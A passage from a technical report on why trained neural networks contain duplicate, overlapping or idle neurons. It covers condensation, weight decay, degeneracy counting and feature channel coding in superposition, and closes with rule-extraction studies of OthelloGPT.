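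Weight decay also acts on near-copies. Suppose two neurons with positive output weights switch on for the same training inputs, but their input weights point in slightly different directions. On those inputs, a single neuron could replace both, with input weights equal to the weighted sum of theirs. The sum of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than their combined length, so the single neuron would have a smaller penalty. Weight decay can thus turn near-copies into exact copies, but once the directions match, merging the neurons would not reduce the penalty further.

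### Condensation

This explains why copies can persist, but not how neurons that start with different random weights become copies. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) reviews work on this process and defines condensation as the tendency of neurons in the same layer to form groups with similar outputs during training.

One explanation starts from symmetry. All the neurons in a layer follow the same equation, so swapping two of them, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's output. If the initial weights are very small, the output is close to zero at first, and every neuron gets practically the same error signal. That signal pulls the neurons' input weights towards a small number of directions. When there are more neurons than directions, some neurons must share a direction.

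In one experiment, a network with 100 hidden ReLU neurons learned a function made of four ReLUs. The neurons first gathered in a few directions, and the number of directions grew as the network fitted more detail. In another, 1,000 hyperbolic-tangent neurons learned a single hyperbolic tangent and ended up in two opposite directions. Opposite directions are equivalent for this activation function, since flipping the sign of the input only flips the sign of the output.

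The effect also appears outside such toy problems, but its strength varies. A small image network trained on handwritten digits had 32 filters, which are neurons that the network applies at every position in the image. By the time the network classified all its training images correctly, the filters had mostly lined up in two opposite directions. It classified 97.6 per cent of the test images correctly. In ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, the last convolutional layer showed clear condensation and the first showed much less.

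The size of the initial weights strongly affects condensation. If they are large, a wide network can fit the data while each weight barely moves from its starting value, so the neurons keep their scattered directions. Xu and colleagues describe condensation as a tendency that the training settings can strengthen or suppress. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, is one setting that strengthens it.

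Weight decay is another cause of duplicate units, though we might expect it to remove them. Xu and colleagues (2026) started from large weights and used weight decay to train 200 neurons on four data points from a function made of two ReLUs. The network fitted the points within about 450 passes through the data, while its neurons still pointed in many directions. The neurons' strengths (input size times output weight) kept shrinking until about pass 16,000. The directions closed up into tight groups only after that, in a run that lasted 80,000 passes.

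### What happens when the error runs out

Training also limits duplication. The gradient for every weight is a sum over the training examples, and each term includes the network's error on that example. When the errors are zero, so is the gradient. Once some neurons have fitted the data, the gradient no longer pushes others to duplicate them.

Copies therefore have to form at the same time, while there is still error for all of them to reduce. Their contributions add up to only the amount the function needs, so each copy supplies a necessary part of it. This is why deleting one of the two copies in the first section broke the network.

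Slack has a simpler origin. A ReLU neuron that is off for every training example has no effect on the output, so it gets no gradient from the loss. It keeps its random starting weights throughout training unless weight decay is used, which shrinks them towards zero without changing their direction.

The same stopping effect could produce overlap. In the previous section, neurons 7 and 8 together stood in for the single literal x5. Suppose two neurons start in different directions, but both respond somewhat more when x5 is on. Training strengthens both. Once their sum gives the right answers, the errors fade, and so does the pressure to turn either neuron into a clean detector of x5. This plausibly explains neurons 7 and 8, but the retraining experiments didn't test it.

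Weight decay keeps the error from reaching zero. It holds the weights slightly below the size that would fit the data exactly, and the small remaining error keeps producing a gradient. Xu and colleagues show that this error causes all of the change in the direction of a neuron's weights. Weight decay itself only shrinks the weights along their current direction, but as they shrink, the error grows and pulls the neurons more strongly into alignment.

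This tidying is slow and doesn't necessarily recover the structure of the function that generated the data. The analysis doesn't show that the final directions match those in that function, and in some experiments there were more groups of neurons than the function had parts. The analysis also covers only two-layer networks with a single input variable, although the researchers saw similar alignment in the weights of a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

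### Small solutions that training seldom finds

If large networks end up with surplus neurons, we could try training a network of exactly the right size. The Game of Life is a good test because we know a small network that solves it. The game takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A cell with exactly three live neighbours is alive at the next step, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and any other cell is dead.

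Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, wrote down a network that computes this rule with 25 weights and biases. Let n be the number of live neighbours, and let c be 1 if the cell itself is alive and 0 if it isn't. The network applies the same three neurons to every cell:

- A = max(0, n + c/10 − 3)
- B = max(0, n + c − 2)
- result = max(0, B − 10A)

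The result is 1 if the cell should be alive and 0 if it should be dead. A final output stage only sharpens these values. For a live cell with three live neighbours, A is 0.1 and B is 2, so the result is 1. With four live neighbours, A is 1.1 and B is 3, so the result is 0.

They then trained networks with this layout from random starting weights, using a million random boards for each. Only 3 of 64 learned the rule. When they tripled the number of neurons in each hidden layer, more than half of the networks succeeded. For predicting two steps ahead, no network of the minimal size succeeded, and the layers had to be four times the minimal width before more than half did. For three or more steps, no width they tried, up to 24 times the minimum, got more than half of the networks to succeed.

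Springer and Kenyon's explanation is the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a large network learns because it happens to contain a small subnetwork with lucky starting weights. The numbers fit this quite well. A network of triple width has six neurons where the minimal one has two, and three where it has one. It therefore contains 15 × 3 = 45 subnetworks with the minimal layout, although they share neurons and so aren't independent attempts. By comparison, three independent attempts, each with a 4.7 per cent chance, would succeed only about 13 per cent of the time. When Springer and Kenyon took one successful set of starting weights for a small network and flipped the sign of a single random weight, training failed about 20 per cent of the time, so luck clearly mattered in the small networks.

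The overview of condensation suggests instead that extra neurons help by letting training escape points where a narrower network would get stuck, rather than by providing more lottery tickets. A narrow network can get stuck where the gradient is zero. If we split one of its neurons into two copies with the same input weights, and divide the output weight between them, the wider network's gradient is also zero. But the copies can now move apart, and this may give the wider network a way to reduce the loss that the narrow one didn't have.

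In both explanations, a network benefits from having more neurons than its function requires because the extra neurons help training find a solution. But we can't tell from the success rates whether these neurons end up as copies, overlapping parts or slack.

Gradient descent can also find the small solution. Springer and Kenyon raised the minimal network's success rate to 14 per cent just by using boards with 35 per cent of the cells alive. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) reports that a single well-chosen board could be enough for a minimal network to learn the rule, and *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) finds that learning becomes much easier with a different activation function. How much surplus a network needs therefore depends on the whole training set-up as well as the function being learned.

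### The fractured representation hypothesis

Kumar and colleagues, whose paper included the skull pictures in the first section, propose that conventional training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured when the network splits one concept into disconnected pieces and uses different pieces in different contexts. The pieces are redundant because one mechanism could have served every context. In this report's terms, fracture is mostly a form of overlap. A representation is entangled when mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another.

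They attribute the duplication to the order of learning. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so every later change built on that symmetry. The conventionally trained network was trained directly on the finished picture and learned the left and right sides separately. Unifying them afterwards would require reorganising weights that already give the right answer, when almost no error is left to drive the change.

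One objection is that the trained network may be tidy in combinations of neurons rather than in single ones. Kumar and colleagues checked this by looking at the main directions of variation in the activations, and by changing the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The trained skull network still looked disordered, while the bred one still changed in meaningful ways. This reasonably answers the simple form of the objection, but it can't rule out a regular structure that a more complicated transformation would reveal.

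The choice of pictures is a bigger problem. Each target came from a network that already had a tidy way of drawing it, and human visitors had selected that network's ancestors over many generations. We would expect a tidy solution to exist in these cases, but we don't know how often one exists for functions in general. And because the training data include every pixel of a single picture, learning its symmetry has no benefit, though it might help a network that has to handle new inputs. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data could unify a fractured representation, but they think it might instead produce only more fracture with a lower loss.

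Gradient descent may not be the only cause of duplicate and overlapping units. In a 2011 experiment, Woolley and Stanley used the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder but replaced the human visitors' choices with a fixed target picture. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals evolved with visitors. This suggests that aiming at a fixed target matters more than the method of adjusting the weights.

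Two later papers also suggest that fracture isn't inevitable. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) finds that networks do form reusable, well-separated parts, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection densities. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) still used gradient descent to fit a fixed target picture, but added a second network that learns to compress the first one's activations. They trained the first network both to draw the picture and to keep its activations easy to compress. Trained this way on a Picbreeder butterfly, it developed visibly more regular internal patterns with nearly the same output. On a division task in modular arithmetic, the same method led the network to generalise in about one-twelfth as many training steps as with weight decay alone.

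The evidence for fracture in language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues take this as clear evidence of separate mechanisms for adding. But a single mechanism could also produce this result if it received the numbers less reliably in one of the contexts. GPT-4 gets both right, but it could do so with either one mechanism or several.

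### Counting the ways to implement a function

So far the explanations have followed individual neurons through training. Another approach is to count how many settings of the weights give each function. If one function has a thousand times as many settings as another, a random search will find it a thousand times as often. Researchers call this multiplicity degeneracy. (The biologists' term in the first section means something different.)

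In a network with layers, some functions are produced by far more parameter settings than others. *Neural Network have a bias towards Highly Decomposable Functions*, a short essay, gives a general formula for the number of settings that produce a function. For each way of breaking the function into one step per layer, the formula multiplies together the number of settings that produce each step, then it adds up these products. Functions that can be broken up in many ways have high totals.

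*Why AI works* (Fink, 2026) gives exact counts for networks of logic functions. In the smallest case, two intermediate functions each take both inputs, a and b, and a final function combines their results. There are 16 possible logic functions of two inputs, so there are 16³ = 4,096 ways to fill the three positions. If the network as a whole computed each of the 16 functions equally often, 256 of these combinations would produce each one.

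| Overall function | Ways to produce it |
|---|---|
| Always yes | 680 |
| a and b | 216 |
| a | 168 |
| a or b, but not both | 168 |

There are 256 ways to get "always yes" just by making the final function always yes, because the intermediate functions can then be anything. The imbalance grows with depth, and in very deep networks nearly all combinations of functions produce "always yes" or "always no".

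Fink presents this as a possible explanation for why neural networks favour simple functions, but he uses an unusual measure of simplicity, in which a function is simpler if nearly all its answers are the same. The number of implementations a function has depends only on how many input combinations get a yes, which is why the single literal a ties with exclusive-or. With three inputs and the same depth, x1 has exactly as many implementations as three-way parity, and "x1 and x2, or not x3" has slightly more than either. So the result doesn't show a preference for short formulas, and it is about networks filled in at random, with no training.

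For networks with continuous weights, we can measure the volume of parameter settings instead of counting them. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Near a solution, the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a volume that shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks, where λ is called the learning coefficient. In the simplest case, if a network has N parameters and N_free of them can change without affecting the loss, then λ = (N − N_free)/2. Solutions with more freedom have a smaller λ, so their share of the volume grows as ε shrinks.

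Idle neurons add more of this kind of freedom than exact copies do. In a network with ten inputs, a neuron whose output weight is zero has eleven free numbers, because its ten input weights and its bias can take any value. An exact copy has to keep its direction, so only its overall scale and its share of the output are free. If volume were the only factor, idle neurons would therefore be much more common than exact copies. Near-copies that switch on for the same training inputs have far more freedom than exact copies, because changes in one can cancel changes in the other. The volume argument therefore helps explain idle neurons and near-copies, but we need condensation to explain exact copies.

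Singular learning theory also needs some adjustment before it applies to real networks. Its standard form describes an ideal statistical learner with unlimited data, whereas gradient descent follows a path from one starting point and may never reach the largest region. The usual coefficient can also count two different functions as equivalent if they have the same average loss. Bushnaq and colleagues instead measure how far a network's outputs move from its original outputs, and allow a small tolerance. Twice the resulting coefficient gives an "effective parameter count", which depends on the tolerance. They consider the choice of tolerance an open problem.

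### Simple functions with untidy implementations

According to the volume argument, training favours simple functions because they have many implementations. Most of those implementations are redundant, so we should expect training to produce redundant networks.

Fink's smallest network can produce "a and b" in 216 ways. In 64 of them, the final function uses only one of the intermediate functions, and the other can be anything. In another 32, one intermediate function can be anything, but the other depends on it. In half of these, the two differ only when a and b are both on, and the final function checks whether they differ. In the other half, they agree only when a and b are both on, and the final function checks whether they agree. Only eight of the 216 have the layout that a person would probably draw, in which each intermediate function passes on one input or its negation and the final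 function combines them. Although all 216 compute the same simple function, one picked at random would have this layout less than 4 per cent of the time.

A more ambitious theory treats deep learning as program synthesis, an automatic search for a program that explains the data. The ideal version goes back to Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s, who gave shorter programs a higher prior probability. His method is impossible to compute, but the hypothesis is that gradient descent does something similar in practice by finding compact mechanisms built from reusable parts. The main support is that researchers have found such mechanisms in some networks, including a trigonometric method for modular addition.

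The theory that training searches for short programs can accommodate exact copies, because a program that runs the same step eight times is hardly longer than one that runs it once. Fracture is harder to reconcile with the theory. A network that draws the left and right halves of a skull by unrelated methods needs a separate description for each half, and a search for short programs should have found one description that covers both.

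No established theory settles this. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic that one is emerging, but they acknowledge that no unified framework yet explains how networks learn so well. The examples on the two sides also come from very different conditions. Image classifiers that reuse the same edge detectors for wheels and faces learned from more than a million photographs in a thousand categories, so a shared part could reduce the error on many of them at once, whereas the skull network learned a single picture. To test conditions between these extremes, Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network to draw two different skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it starts to represent their common symmetry only once.

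## How one logical clause is computed on many neurons

Repetition can be useful, although the extra neurons so far have looked like leftovers from training, such as copies that add nothing to the weight decay penalty. A layer that has to compute many clauses (the ANDs in a DNF) can compute each one on several neurons and let different clauses share neurons. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, call this feature channel coding and argue that small networks learn it when trained on logical formulas.

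A feature is a property of the input that a network computes, such as whether a clause is true. A feature channel is the set of neurons that compute one feature in parallel, and the list of those neurons is the feature's code. For the clause "x and y", both inputs have the same positive weight on every neuron in the code, and each neuron computes max(0, x + y − 1), the ReLU version of AND.

### Three clauses on six neurons

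Suppose a layer of six neurons has to compute three clauses, "x1 and x2", "x3 and x4", and "x5 and x6". We give each clause three neurons, so that any two clauses share one neuron. Every neuron has a bias of −1. The table shows the weights and the neurons' values for two inputs.

| Neuron | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 | Value if only x1 and x2 are on | Value if only x1 and x3 are on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
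| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When x1 and x2 are on, all three neurons for the clause "x1 and x2" fire. When x1 and x3 are on, no clause is true, but neuron 3 fires anyway because it adds up inputs from two clauses. The other two neurons for "x1 and x2" stay off. If the output neuron adds up the six values and outputs yes when the total is above 2, it classifies both inputs correctly, since the totals are 3 and 1.

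If neuron 3 were the only neuron for both clauses, the network couldn't distinguish these two inputs. A clause that shares a neuron must therefore be repeated on other neurons.

This layer gains nothing from sharing neurons, because three clauses would fit on three neurons without it. But the number of possible codes grows faster than the number of neurons. From nine neurons, we can choose twelve sets of three so that no two sets share more than one neuron. If at most two inputs are on at a time, the nine neurons can therefore compute twelve clauses, compared with only nine if each clause had its own neuron. Representing more features than there are neurons is called superposition, and the unwanted activity that features cause in one another's channels is called interference.

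Without the limit on how many inputs are on, the computation can fail. If x1, x3 and x5 are all on in the example, neurons 1, 3 and 5 all misfire. The total is 3, the same as for a true clause, so the network wrongly outputs yes.

This kind of redundancy is overlap rather than duplication, as the first section defines those terms. Neurons 1 and 2 both fire for "x1 and x2", but only neuron 1 fires for "x5 and x6".

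### Codes in a trained network

Adler and colleagues looked for such codes in a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. They trained it to compute an OR of eight clauses, each an AND of two inputs, with every input in exactly one clause. The training data was 30,000 random examples, each with two to six inputs on.

The raw weights show no obvious pattern. The researchers then put the columns of paired inputs next to each other and kept only the neurons with a positive weight to the output. In these neurons, the two columns of each pair are nearly identical, and the signs of the weights give the codes. A clause's code is the set of these neurons in which both of its inputs have positive weights:

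- "x3 and x11": neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15
- "x9 and x13": neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14
- "x5 and x12": neurons 6, 8, 9, 10 and 15

All of these neurons have negative biases, as AND requires. Neuron 4 also helps compute three other clauses, including "x0 and x4", so it misfires when only x3 and x4 are on. But on that input only two of the six neurons in the code for "x3 and x11" fire, while all six fire when the clause is true.

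Unlike any neuron in the hand-built example, neuron 3 in the trained network can push the answer towards no. It does so when x3 and x4 are both on, because its weights from them are positive and its weight to the output is negative. Its weights from x3 and x11 have opposite signs and largely cancel. Adler and colleagues call neurons that push towards no "negative witnesses" and those that push towards yes "positive witnesses".

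For formulas of this type, the weights are enough to recover the whole formula. The researchers ignored the signs of the weights and matched each input with the input whose weight column correlated most strongly with its own. This almost always gave all the correct pairs if the network had been trained on enough examples to generalise well.

The voting mechanism explains how a network can work with shared neurons, but this network didn't need to share them. It had sixteen neurons for eight clauses, so each clause could have had its own. Adler and colleagues suggest that training settles on shared codes because there are many more ways to arrange them. This fits the volume argument in the previous section, but they haven't tested it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes another possible cause. Random starting weights can put several features on the same neuron,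 and noise or some penalties on the network can keep them there even when there is plenty of room.

### Other formulas and a simple vision task

Adler and colleagues found similar codes in networks trained on several other tasks, all with one hidden layer.

| Task | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| ANDs of three inputs and one negated input | The negated input has a negative weight on the clause's neurons, and the other three have positive weights |
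| An OR of all the inputs | The biases of the positive witnesses are close to zero (0.008 on average, against −0.61 for an OR of ANDs) |
| An AND of ORs, such as "(x3 or x11) and (x9 or x12) and …" | The network computes the equivalent "not (neither x3 nor x11, or neither x9 nor x12, or …)" |
| Whether 128 inputs include four 1s in a row | Each of the possible positions has its own code |

In the third task, the hidden neurons computed ANDs of negated inputs, mostly as negative witnesses. The researchers had expected the hidden neurons to compute the ORs and the output neuron to combine them with AND. A network's internal formula can therefore differ from the one that generated its training data, even when the two are logically equivalent.

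The last task comes closest to superposition. Four 1s in a row can start at 125 positions, and the codes for these positions use only 70 neurons in total. Each code uses 12.8 neurons on average, so each neuron is part of about 23 codes on average. Two codes share 2.35 neurons on average, about as many as two random sets of that size would.

### How often the codes occur and when they form

To measure how many of these sign patterns would occur by chance, Adler and colleagues trained networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons on formulas with 2 to 64 clauses of four inputs each. For each clause, they counted the positive witnesses in which all four inputs have positive weights, and compared the counts with those for random weights with the same share of positive signs.

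With 64 neurons and four clauses, the average clause had 14 such neurons. About half of the neurons in these networks are positive witnesses, so if each sign were a coin flip, we would expect 32 × 1/16 = 2. The difference is much smaller for long formulas. In another series, also described in a Red Hat article, networks with 4 to 128 neurons learned formulas with 64 clauses. The all-positive pattern occurred about twice as often as chance predicts in the smallest networks and almost 1.7 times as often in the largest. At those rates, chance alone would produce half or more of the patterns, so a single one is weak evidence that a neuron belongs to a clause's code.

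The codes form early in training. In networks with 32 neurons and four clauses, the number of all-positive patterns rose sharply during the first pass through the training data and stopped rising after the second. The reported error was still around 55 per cent when the positive witnesses had settled, and it disappeared only after the negative witnesses had formed their own pattern, typically three negative weights and one positive.

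One version of this pattern has weights of −1, −1, −1 and 2 and a bias of 1. If all four inputs are on, the sum is zero and the neuron stays off. If the input with the positive weight is on but any of the others is off, the neuron fires and pushes the answer towards no. This pattern was especially useful because the false training examples were near misses, with three of a clause's four inputs on.

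### When the clauses no longer fit

In all three sizes of network, errors began to build up when the number of clauses reached roughly the number of hidden neurons. Adler and colleagues explain this with a simple estimate. Suppose there are j hidden neurons, ℓ inputs and k clauses of four inputs each. If half of the neurons are positive witnesses and half of their weights are positive, they have jℓ/4 positive weights in total. A clause uses four of these on each neuron in its code, so the average code has room for about

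jℓ/(16k) neurons.

With 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 clauses, this gives 2, close to what the researchers measured. Errors started when the average fell below 1.5 to 2. They conclude that the network has no "Plan B" once the codes no longer fit.

The estimate isn't a strict limit, because one positive weight can count towards several clauses that include the same input. With 32 inputs and 64 clauses, random signs would produce as many all-positive patterns as the formula allows. The share of positive witnesses also varies. When the researchers trained a network with 32 neurons to compute three formulas at once (24 clauses), only three or four neurons were negative witnesses. The network got all three answers right on 95 per cent of test inputs. With four formulas (32 clauses), error rates were around one in three.

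These experiments show that codes and accuracy decline together, but not that interference causes the errors. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this causal link more directly in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*. They trained a network with eight neurons on eight clauses of four inputs, then split each neuron into two that each received half the inputs. They removed enough small weights to keep the total number of non-zero weights the same, and continued training.

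| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eight original neurons | 78.7% |
| Sixteen neurons, inputs split at random | 88.7% |
| Sixteen neurons, each clause's inputs kept together | 99.4% |

Since the number of weights didn't change, extra parameters can't explain the improvement. Extra neurons alone probably don't explain it either, because in other comparisons by Kong and colleagues, networks with the same number of neurons and weights generally did worse if the split neurons could share inputs. The method also improved accuracy on image classification, mostly in narrow networks. In the image classification tests, grouping inputs by their apparent features worked no better than splitting them at random, so the researchers probably hadn't found the features the network uses.

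### How many features a few neurons can compute

Adler's networks failed at about one clause per neuron, but in theory a network can compute many more clauses per neuron. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, distinguish between storing features and computing them. If only a few of m features are on at once, about log m neurons are enough to store which ones are on. To compute m ANDs of two inputs each, a network needs at least about √(m log m) neurons, ignoring constant factors.

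The lower bound comes from counting. Suppose the same architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of m ANDs, depending only on its weights. Even a fixed set of m ANDs can be ordered in m! ways, so the weights must contain at least log₂(m!) bits, which is roughly m log₂ m. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n² must be at least proportional to m log m, so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n ANDs. For 1,000 ANDs, log₂(1,000!) is about 8,530 bits, which would take a layer of at least 93 neurons at one bit per weight.

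Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this bound, with about √m · log m neurons. In the simplest version, each AND gets a random code of about log m neurons. The network averages the values over each code, which dilutes interference from any one shared neuron, and then rounds the results so that errors don't build up from layer to layer. This version allows at most two inputs to be on at once. Allowing v inputs multiplies the number of neurons by about v · 2ᵛ · log m. For ten inputs, v · 2ᵛ alone is 10,240.

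The lower bound applies to an architecture that must handle every possible list, so a network for one fixed task may need fewer neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), by Hänni, Mendel, Vaintrob and Chan, describes a single layer that computes the AND of every pair of inputs. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are on. We read off the AND of a particular pair by averaging the neurons connected to both inputs. In one version, the number of neurons grows only as the eighth power of log d for d inputs, which is small relative to d only when d is extremely large. A million inputs would need about 25 billion neurons, before constant factors, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

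Hänni and colleagues also prove that networks with random weights are very likely to behave like their construction. Being able to read a clause from a layer's activations therefore doesn't by itself show that the network learned to compute it in training or that later layers use it.

### Superposition learned in training

Whether training finds such solutions depends on the loss function. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 ReLU neurons to compute 100 functions, one for each input. Each function returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. On average, only two inputs were active at a time. With the usual squared error, the network learned half of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it learned all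 100 about equally well.

The second network uses a clear code in which each function has five to seven neurons and each neuron is shared by ten to twelve functions. To test the code, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations for one input onto another input's neurons. Whenever the two codes had the same number of neurons, the second input's output was the strongest. But repetition doesn't remove all of the interference. The network's outputs are only about 81 per cent as large as they should be, which keeps the unwanted activity in other outputs small.

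Gibson's *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* describes a similar code in another small network. The network receives a handful of tokens from a large vocabulary and has to give them equal probability. Each token has its own set of neurons, and the network treats a token as present if its whole set is active. It occasionally includes a wrong token when the correct tokens' neurons happen to cover that token's whole set. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for checking membership in a set, makes the same kind of error.

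Both examples support the claim that training can produce superposition more strongly than the logical formulas do, because their networks handle more features than they have neurons. But these networks have only one hidden layer and perform artificial tasks, and Gibson points out that his result is not evidence about large language models.

### Listing rules by neuron or by channel

Feature channels can make a rule set much longer than the formula, even when the network computes the formula correctly. In the example with six neurons, neuron 1 fires when any two of x1, x2, x5 and x6 are on. Writing this as ANDs takes six rules, of which two are clauses in the formula and four describe misfires. Neurons 3 and 5 also need six rules each, and the other three neurons need one each, so a list by neuron has 21 rules for a formula with three clauses. The list contains each clause three times, plus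 twelve rules that describe misfires.

A method like DeepRED could avoid most of this by using only neurons 2, 4 and 6, which each compute one clause exactly. But with twelve clauses on nine neurons, each neuron serves four clauses and has eight inputs. Those inputs form 28 pairs, so each neuron needs 28 rules, and the full list would have 252 rules for a formula with only twelve clauses. Neuron 4 in the trained network also serves four clauses. If its positive weights were equal and we ignored the negative ones, it too would need 28 rules, and 24 of them would be false.

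A list by channel has one line for each clause, such as "x1 and x2, on neurons 1, 2 and 3". It is about as short as the formula but also shows which neurons compute each clause. Repeated neurons lengthen a line slightly but don't add rules.

The shorter list is less faithful because it leaves out interference and the negative witnesses. Adler and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy on the task with four 1s in a row. They ignored the network's output and answered yes if every neuron in at least one position's code was active enough. Over 50 trained networks, this missed 7.7 per cent of the true cases and gave a false yes in 6.8 per cent of the others, compared with 1.7 and 0.7 per cent for the networks themselves. But for 83 per cent of the inputs, the codes identified exactly which positions had four 1s in a row, although the networks had learned only to detect whether there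 were any.

To write a list by channel, we also need to know which features a layer receives. In these experiments, either the inputs were the features, or the researchers knew how an earlier layer had mixed the features and could undo the mixing. In a deeper network, each layer receives the codes of the layer before, so an error in decoding one layer would carry over to the next. Adler and colleagues propose decoding the layers in order, but they don't yet have a general method for decoding layers after the first.

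## Whether networks should be read as sets of rules

The networks in the previous section had one hidden layer and learned formulas that researchers had written down. Board games allow a harder test that still has a known answer, because their rules are exact and a network can learn to follow them from examples of play alone. If rule sets describe any large network well, they should describe one trained on a board game well.

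The most closely studied example is OthelloGPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. It takes as input the list of squares played so far and outputs a probability for each possible next move. The training games consisted of random legal moves, so the model could learn only which moves are legal, not strategy. The researchers never gave it the rules or a picture of the board, but more than 99 per cent of its predictions are legal.

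In Othello, a player may place a piece on an empty square if, in at least one of the eight directions, an unbroken line of the opponent's pieces starts next to that square and ends at one of the player's own pieces. The opponent's pieces in that line then change colour.

The first of those sentences becomes very long when written as a flat rule set. It needs one AND for each combination of an empty square, a direction and a number of captured pieces that fits on the board, such as "C1 is empty, D1 and E1 are the opponent's, and F1 is the player's own". The standard 64-square board has 1,036 such patterns.

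### Board patterns in OthelloGPT

OthelloGPT has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. The earlier layers build a representation of the board from the list of moves, and the later ones use it to find legal moves. The evidence for this representation comes from linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations, with weights trained to predict what is on a given square.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the first probes gave a misleading picture of the way the model represents the board. Li and colleagues trained probes to tell black, white and empty squares apart. Linear probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong, while small neural-network probes got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong, so the representation seemed complicated. Neel Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes to tell the current player's pieces from the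 opponent's. These were right more than 99 per cent of the time from the end of layer 4.

A piece's colour is an exclusive-or of two facts: whether the piece belongs to the player whose turn it is, and whether that player is black. A threshold on a weighted sum of the two facts can't compute the colour. The representation is simple only when pieces are described by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, instead of by colour.

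The 2024 analysis that first described OthelloGPT as a "bag of heuristics" looked at how the later layers use this board. A heuristic here is a simple, local rule that is usually right. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns making one particular square legal, with an F1 score above 0.99. The F1 score combines how often the pattern is present when the neuron fires with how often the neuron fires when the pattern is present, and a score of 1 means no errors of either kind. In layers 4 to 6, neurons scoring above 0.99 covered 75.2 per cent of the 1,036 patterns.

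Some of the rules in earlier layers are less reliable. One neuron in layer 1 fires if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, and then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. These labels are sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct them.

### From neurons to formulas

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules with decision trees, much as DeepRED does. For each neuron, they trained a tree to predict its activation from 320 yes-or-no facts about the board, such as "E2 is the opponent's" or "E2 has just changed colour". They limited each path through the tree to four facts, and the paths that led to high activation together formed the neuron's DNF.

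In layer 5, the trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well, meaning that a tree accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activation. Because this standard is fairly generous, the researchers also tested whether the rest of the network could work with the trees. They replaced the well-described neurons in several layers with their trees' outputs, and the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Performance fell sharply when they instead removed these neurons or fixed them at their average values, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture most of what later layers need from these neurons, although the neurons without good trees kept working normally throughout.

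A more specific test gave a weaker result. For each of the 60 squares a player can move to, the researchers chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose formulas matched one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the other was.

| Effect on the square's probability | Matching pattern, all 60 squares | Other pattern, all 60 squares | Matching pattern, 48 outer squares | Other pattern, 48 outer squares |
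|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly matter more for the pattern their formulas describe. But even for the outer squares, about two-thirds of the moves kept more than a tenth of their original probability after every neuron identified for the pattern was turned off. Singh and colleagues conclude that they have missed other mechanisms that predict the same moves. This looks like overlap, although the test doesn't show whether the missing mechanisms are further rules or something else.

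The model's representation of the board seems to have no such backup. When the researchers removed the directions their linear probes used at the end of layer 5 and trained new probes, probe accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 per cent, which is chance level for three options. OthelloGPT therefore has several ways to recognise a legal move but, at that layer, only one copy of the board that a linear probe can read.

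### Neurons and steps that resist rules

More than half of the neurons in layer 5 have no good tree. This is partly because the trees' paths are too short. A pattern with three captured pieces has five conditions, but each path could test at most four. By this count, 440 of the 1,036 patterns are too long for a single path to represent exactly. Other neurons may depend on quantities that vary continuously, or may make sense only as part of a group.

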